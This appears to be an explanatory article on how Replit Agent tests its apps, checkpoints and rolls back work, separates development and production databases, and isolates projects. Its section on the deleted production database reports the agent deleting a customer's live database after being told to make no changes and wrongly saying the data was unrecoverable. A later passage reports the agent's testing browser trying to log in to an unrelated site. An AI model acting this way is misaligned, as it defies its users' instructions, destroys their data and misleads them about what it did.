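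The bigger limitation is that people wrote the test plans for ViBench, as Vaezipoor explains, whereas in Replit Agent the agent that built the app also writes the plan. If the agent misunderstood the request, the plan will probably repeat the mistake. Suppose the restaurant owner also asked for a way for guests to leave the waiting list, and the agent left it out. The agent would probably leave it out of the plan too, and the subagent would then correctly report that everything on the plan works. Browser testing is therefore good at catching broken features that the agent believes it has built, including most Potemkin interfaces, but poor at catching missing features that the agent never considered. When tests leave something out, Replit advises users to describe the app in more detail and name the most important things people will do in it.

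Outside evidence suggests that self-testing is useful. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a paper on another benchmark that tests generated apps in a browser, reports a correlation of 0.72 between how much models tested their apps while building them and how well they scored. This doesn't prove that testing caused the better results, because stronger models may both test more and write better code. The paper also reports that agreement between evaluators ranged from 31.8% to 93.6%. ViBench's 99% applies to one evaluator on one set of tests, and other browser-testing agents may be much less reliable.

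### Faults that a browser can't show

Some faults don't affect what an app does, at least at first. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, da Mota (2026), of the Federal University of Pernambuco in Brazil, looked for such faults in apps from Replit and two competitors, v0 and Lovable. Da Mota gave each tool the same prompt three times, asking for an app in which visitors to a nature park could report wildlife sightings and safety problems on a map. Da Mota then ran the nine projects, without correcting them, through SonarQube, a static analysis program that looks for bugs and for "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain.

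| Total for three projects | Replit | v0 | Lovable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 48,411 | 27,583 | 17,081 |
| Issues | 463 | 254 | 390 |
| Issues per 1,000 lines | 9.56 | 9.21 | 22.83 |
| Duplicated lines | about 60% | 7% or less | 0% |
| Estimated repair time | 28 hours | 16 hours | 63 hours |

Of Replit's 463 issues, 455 were code smells and 8 were bugs. SonarQube rated 46% of the issues as major, the highest share of the three tools, but none as critical. Replit had about as many issues per line of code as v0, but it used far more code to meet the same request, so each of its apps had nearly twice as many issues.

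The duplication is the most striking result. Suppose the waiting-list app has two copies of the code that calculates a guest's expected wait, one for the guest's page and one for the owner's. Both pages show the right time, so every browser test passes. Later the user asks the agent to allow 15 minutes per table instead of 10, and the agent changes only one copy. The two pages now disagree, but a browser test would fail only if it compared them. Da Mota doesn't say which code is duplicated. Some of it may come from templates that Replit copies into every project, which would be less worrying than a model that keeps rewriting its own functions.

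Replit's two most common issues are also invisible in a browser. One is unnecessary type assertions, which are notes to the program that checks the code; these notes are removed before the app runs. The other is generic page elements labelled as, for example, buttons, where real button elements would be more accessible. Playwright can find and click both the labelled elements and real buttons.

SonarQube, by contrast, analyzes code without running the app. It would miss the broken "Join" button, so the study doesn't show whether the apps worked. Three projects from one prompt are also a small sample, and many of the warnings may not matter much. Da Mota cites earlier research in which developers fixed only 13% of the issues SonarQube reported, on average.

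The study probably didn't include Replit's quality checks either. Da Mota used the free versions in May 2026. According to Replit's *Starter Plan*, an earlier edition of its documentation, free users could build only in Lite mode, and Replit's *Agent Modes* says browser testing and Code Optimizations were both off in Lite. Replit's *Code Optimizations* describes that feature as a setting for paying users in which the agent reviews and simplifies its own code. If those pages describe the product as it was in May, the results show what the agent writes without those checks, and paying users may get cleaner code. Da Mota plans to repeat the test with paid versions.

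### Agent 4's checks before a merge

Agent 4 combines browser tests with checks of the code itself. Zhong and colleagues' abstract on its design lists three checks that a task's changes go through before the agent merges them into the main version.

The first is type checking, a form of static analysis that looks for mismatched data types. For instance, if one task changes a guest's table number from a number to text, the type checker can find other code that still does arithmetic with it. This is especially useful when several agents have worked on separate copies of a project.

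Agent 4 also replays browser tests from earlier sessions. Because the subagent writes its tests as code, Replit can save them and run them again without paying for a model to choose each step. If the waiting list worked last week and a new task breaks it, the old test will fail. Saved tests can also fail for harmless reasons, for example when a user renames the "Join" button "Sign up". They cover only the features that existed when the subagent wrote them, so an old test can't detect an untranslated heading in a section that another agent has just added.

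The last check is an automated code review, in which a model reads the changes. It is the most likely of the three to catch duplicated code or a change that works but doesn't fit the rest of the project. Replit hasn't published how many faults each check finds or how often the checks hold up a change that was fine. According to Replit, the user can see the test results and a live preview when a task is finished, and then decide whether to apply the changes.

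## What the user decides and how changes are undone

In 2024, Replit still expected users to supervise the agent. Its later steps were less reliable and users needed a way to undo them, so the first version automatically saved the code at every major step, according to LangChain. Beginners could undo changes with a button, and experienced users could work with the saved versions directly.

By May 2025, Catasta was describing users who "don't want to be bothered" while the agent is working properly. In the interview *Building Replit Agent v2*, Catasta said that people took about a week to get used to each gain in autonomy and then wanted more. The team had started version 2 cautiously and let it run longer as employees and early-access users reported good results. Waiting times grew roughly tenfold. Some users were shocked for the first week, but Catasta said the complaints faded once they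 saw how much debugging the agent saved them. Users could leave, get a phone notification when the agent asked for feedback, and stop or redirect it at any time.

Catasta also pointed to the falling share of users who edited code by hand. But Replit had been hiding its code editor since the first version of the agent, and by then it took some effort to find. That may partly explain the drop, as may an influx of users who had never written code.

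In the late-2025 talk on autonomy, Catasta compared coding agents to two kinds of self-driving car. Most agents need a programmer to supervise them, much as a Tesla needs a licensed driver who is ready to take the wheel. Replit wanted its agent to be more like a Waymo, a driverless taxi whose passengers sit in the back. The user decides what to build and leaves the technical decisions to the agent. Catasta said autonomy needn't mean long runs, because an agent can finish a small job quickly without asking any technical questions.

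But few people describe software as precisely as a taxi passenger can give an address. Catasta had said earlier that very few users were willing to write a full specification. Some technical decisions also change what the user gets. Suppose a restaurant owner asks the agent to make guests disappear from the waiting list once they are seated. The agent can delete each guest's record or mark it as "seated". The page looks the same either way, but the owner can count last month's guests only if the agent kept the records.

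### Complaints about Agent 3

Some users complained that Agent 3 did more work than they asked for, and Catasta responded in a forum post, *Replit is listening*, about a week after the agent's launch in September 2025. Replit had also found cases where browser testing ran too long. Older projects were a particular problem because the agent tended to repair weaknesses in existing code, and a project with many of them could overwhelm it.

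Replit added a setting with four levels of autonomy:

- Low was the closest to version 2.
- Medium was Replit's recommendation for projects begun with version 1 or 2.
- High was its recommendation for new projects, because the agent would catch problems earlier.
- Max was for the longest runs.

Catasta put the cost at around $10 per hour of autonomous work without the more expensive high-power model, and warned that it could vary a lot. At that rate, a run of the maximum 200 minutes would cost about $33. Some users reported paying much more. One paid $2.94 for seven minutes, or about $25 an hour, compared with the $6 to $8 they remembered from version 2, and had to undo all of the work. The same user later reported spending $10.22 in a day trying to get the agent to fix a flickering page. The agent never fixed it, and the page's loading time rose from 1.3 seconds to at least 18.

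Users in a second thread, *Agent 3-va (variable autonomy)*, were happier with the new settings. One worked all day at the Medium level, with browser testing off, for $11.15. Another paid $2.38 for a review of an entire codebase, and a third was puzzled by a charge of $1.38 for two minutes and nine small changes. These users chose to post, so their reports can't establish a typical price, but they do show why an hourly rate is hard to budget with. A day of work includes a lot of time when the agent isn't running, and two minutes of agent time can involve very different amounts of work.

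Catasta argued that Agent 3 would often cost less for the same functionality because it fixed more bugs along the way. That could be true even if each request cost more, but Replit gave no figures.

### Where the user gives approval

Replit introduced Plan mode a few days before Agent 3. In this mode the agent asks questions, discusses ideas and writes a to-do list. The user then switches to Build mode to have the agent do the work. Some forum users found the switching clumsy. One objected to paying $0.12 for a message in which the agent only asked the user to switch to Build mode.

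Planning is now part of the ordinary conversation. Users can ask for a plan or type `/plan`, and the agent often makes one without being asked. According to Replit, the plan contains the steps, the criteria for success and a list of what is out of scope. That list lets users rule out the kind of extra work that annoyed Agent 3's users before they pay for it. Replit advises users to tell the agent to wait for approval if they want to read the plan before it starts building.

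Agent 4 asks the user for two decisions. The user first reads the proposed tasks and accepts them or asks for a revised plan. When a task is finished, the user applies the changes or dismisses them, so bad work needn't reach the main version. If the user cancels a task that is already being built, Replit discards the work and can't restore it.

With Missions, the user approves even less of the individual work. They set an outcome, a budget and boundaries, and a large group of agents looks for a way to achieve the outcome. One of Replit's examples is "win our first 10 paying enterprise customers". During setup, Missions asks what counts as an enterprise customer and whether a paid trial is enough or the customer must sign an annual contract. The agents use the answers to choose which companies to approach and to measure their progress, so if paid trials count, ten cheap trials would meet the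 goal even if none of those customers stayed.

Replit's own test case was DataCat, an internal platform for monitoring applications. In two days and within a $3,000 budget, the agents built dashboards, alerts and a way to trace requests through an app, then tested the result against performance and reliability goals. At the $10 an hour that Catasta quoted for Agent 3, $3,000 would pay for 300 hours of work, or about six agents running nonstop for two days. This is only a rough estimate, since models and prices have changed. In its announcement, Replit doesn't report the test results or how much help the agents needed from its engineers.

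### What a checkpoint contains

Users who supervise the agent less depend more on being able to undo its work. Replit Agent saves a checkpoint when it finishes a feature, reaches a milestone or has tested a stable version, and before it tries to fix a serious fault. Since October 2025, it has also saved one when the user moves from planning to building.

Programmers normally save versions of their code with Git, which records the state of a project's files in commits. Git alone can't restore a whole app, because the database and many installed packages are usually outside it. In *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, a December 2025 post, Brewster and Chávez describe a checkpoint made up of a Git commit, a snapshot of the project's disk and a snapshot of its PostgreSQL database, which runs on the same kind of storage.

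Replit divides each disk into chunks of 16 MiB (a MiB is slightly more than a megabyte). Chunks never change once written. A list called the manifest records which chunks make up the disk, and in what order. To save a checkpoint of a 10 GiB disk, Replit copies the manifest's 640 pointers to chunks, without copying the data itself.

Suppose the agent then edits a file stored in chunk 3. Replit writes a new version of that chunk and changes one pointer:

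```text
Checkpoint 1:   1   2   3    4   ...   640
Current disk:   1   2   3b   4   ...   640
```

The two versions share 639 chunks. To go back, Replit uses the old list again, and chunk 3 is still there. This method is called copy-on-write because data is copied only when something changes it.

Storing only the changed chunks saves a lot of space. If an app has 100 checkpoints and three chunks change between each one and the next, the changes take up less than 5 GiB, while 100 full copies would take up 1,000 GiB. However, even a one-letter edit needs a new 16 MiB chunk.

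Forks work the same way. A fork gets its own copy of the manifest, and each project then writes new chunks without affecting the other's. This makes it practical for Agent 4 to give each background task a full copy of the project.

The agent can run Git commands, including ones that delete or rewrite earlier commits. Replit therefore keeps a second, append-only copy of the Git history, where new commits can be added but existing ones can't be removed. If the agent damages the history inside the project, Replit can recover it from this copy.

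A rollback also resets the agent's memory and conversation, because otherwise the agent might assume that a feature removed by the rollback still existed. Users who go back too far can roll forward again, but once they make new changes, the later checkpoints end up on a separate branch of the history, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

### The earlier system for databases

Before Replit moved new development databases to its own storage in December 2025, it rented them from Neon, a database company. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, explains on Neon's blog how the two companies restored data. Neon kept a continuous record of changes, typically for up to seven days, and could create a branch, a copy-on-write version of the database as it had been at a given moment. To show a user how their app had looked three days earlier, Replit would:

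1. Ask Neon for a branch from the exact time of the checkpoint.
2. Connect a temporary copy of the app to that branch.
3. Load the matching Git commit and the agent's memory from that time.

The user could try the old version without changing the current data. If they decided to go back permanently, the branch replaced the current database.

Because of the seven-day limit, a month-old commit would still be available, but the matching database usually wouldn't. With the newer system, users can restore the development database to any of the agent's checkpoints, according to Replit's *Database*.

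### The deleted production database

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Fortune reported that Lemkin had told the agent to make no further changes, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent told Lemkin that the data couldn't be recovered, but he got it back. Masad apologised and announced new safeguards, including separate databases for development and live use.

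Until then, an app's development and live versions had shared one database. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that this made changes simple but put deployed apps at risk. If the agent emptied a table while experimenting, customers lost their data. Copies of an app could also share a database with the original, because forking an app copied its database's connection address. Replit didn't shut down the last of those shared databases until June 2026.

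*A Safer Way to Vibe Code* (AI Pulse Trends, 2025) describes the separation of development and production databases as an option at first, which users could select with a checkbox when putting an app online. On its current infrastructure, Replit creates the production database automatically the first time a user publishes an app that has data. The agent can change the development database, but it accesses production data only through a read-only copy. Users can still edit live data by hand, according to Replit's *Development and production*.

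This is a stronger safeguard than telling the agent to stop, as Lemkin had done, because a model can ignore an instruction but can't write to a database if it lacks write permission.

### Changes that still reach live data

Separate databases have to keep the same structure, or new code will look for columns that don't exist in production. When a user publishes an update, Replit compares the two structures and works out the changes needed. It uses an existing program for this instead of a model, so the same difference always leads to the same result.

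Renaming a column shows where this can go wrong. Suppose the agent changes `phone` to `mobile` in the waiting-list app. A program that sees only the two structures finds that one column has disappeared and another has appeared. There are two ways to get from the first to the second:

```sql
-- Keeps the phone numbers
ALTER TABLE guests RENAME COLUMN phone TO mobile;

-- Deletes the phone numbers
ALTER TABLE guests DROP COLUMN phone;
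ALTER TABLE guests ADD COLUMN mobile text;
```

Replit asks the user whether a database change was a rename. If they don't confirm that it was, the old data is lost. Replit also flags changes that could remove data, applies nothing without approval, and lets the user try the new version on a temporary copy of the production database. Even so, someone who has never seen a database has to answer a technical question correctly, which Replit Agent was supposed to spare them.

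The published app can also write to production. If the agent adds a nightly clean-up that deletes the wrong guest records, and the user publishes it, the separation won't prevent the loss. The table below compares several ways of losing data.

| What happens | What could prevent it | What could repair it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent empties a development table | A clear plan, but no technical barrier | Rollback, with the database included |
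| The agent tries to empty a production table | Its read-only access | No repair needed |
| The user approves a change that drops a live column | Replit's warning and the trial copy | Restoring the production database |
| Published code deletes live records | Testing before publication | Restoring the production database and correcting the code |
| The app sends an email or charges a card | Approval or a limit set beforehand | An apology or a refund |

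Rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database, which has its own recovery system. By default, users can restore the database to any second of the past seven days. Pro, Teams and Enterprise customers can extend this to 28 days, and anyone can switch recovery off. Replit's *Data recovery* explains that users can look through the old data without changing anything before they restore it.

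Restoring production discards everything written since the chosen moment. If the clean-up deletes guests at noon and the owner restores the 11:59 version at three o'clock, the deleted guests return, but three hours of new bookings disappear. The faulty code also keeps running until the owner corrects it or rolls it back, then publishes again.

Replit's documentation is inconsistent about whether a rollback restores the development database. According to *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, a rollback restores it only if the user selects "Database". The newer *Data recovery* lists it among the things a rollback restores. Replit's current guide shows a confirmation window with a database checkbox, so users can check that window before they agree.

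### What rollback can't undo

A checkpoint covers only what Replit stores, so rolling back to one can't recall an email, reverse a card payment or remove a message from another company's service. A rollback can even cause an app to repeat an action. For example, if the waiting-list app records which guests it has notified and a rollback erases that record, the app may email them all again.

More of the agent's work now falls into this category. In November 2026, Replit (2026) announced that the agent could buy supplies for a business and run Google ads while the owner controls the spending. A spending limit caps the loss from a bad purchase, but getting the money back depends on the seller. Agents also sometimes go where they shouldn't. One of the forum users who complained about Agent 3 reported that its testing browser had opened an unrelated website and tried to log in.

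Actions like these need approval first. Chávez (2026) takes a similar view of security in *Replit's Architecture Behind Secure Agent Work*, writing that Replit plans to automate more of its response to newly discovered flaws, while people set the policies and decide where the system needs approval or can be interrupted.

### Stronger walls between projects

Replit also has to stop an agent, or the code it writes, from reaching other customers' projects. Each project runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on a shared machine. For years these sandboxes were containers, which keep programs apart but share the machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A serious flaw in the kernel could let a program in one container reach the others.

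In November 2025, Replit began rebuilding the system around microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. A program that takes over the kernel in its own sandbox still has to break out of the virtual machine to reach other users. Chávez, Dellaluce and Abdulhussein say starting again was easier than adapting the old system. Replit was using the new one internally by February 2026 and has since moved hundreds of millions of projects to it.

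Virtual machines usually take longer to start than containers, so Replit keeps some virtual machines running in advance and attaches a customer's disk to one when it is needed. Containers still separate the programs within each sandbox.

The new system had an early test in October 2026, when researchers disclosed several flaws in widely used software, including the Linux kernel. According to Chávez, Replit's existing isolation prevented attackers from exploiting the kernel flaws on its platform. An agent can still delete its project's files inside its own sandbox, and the user would need a checkpoint to restore them.
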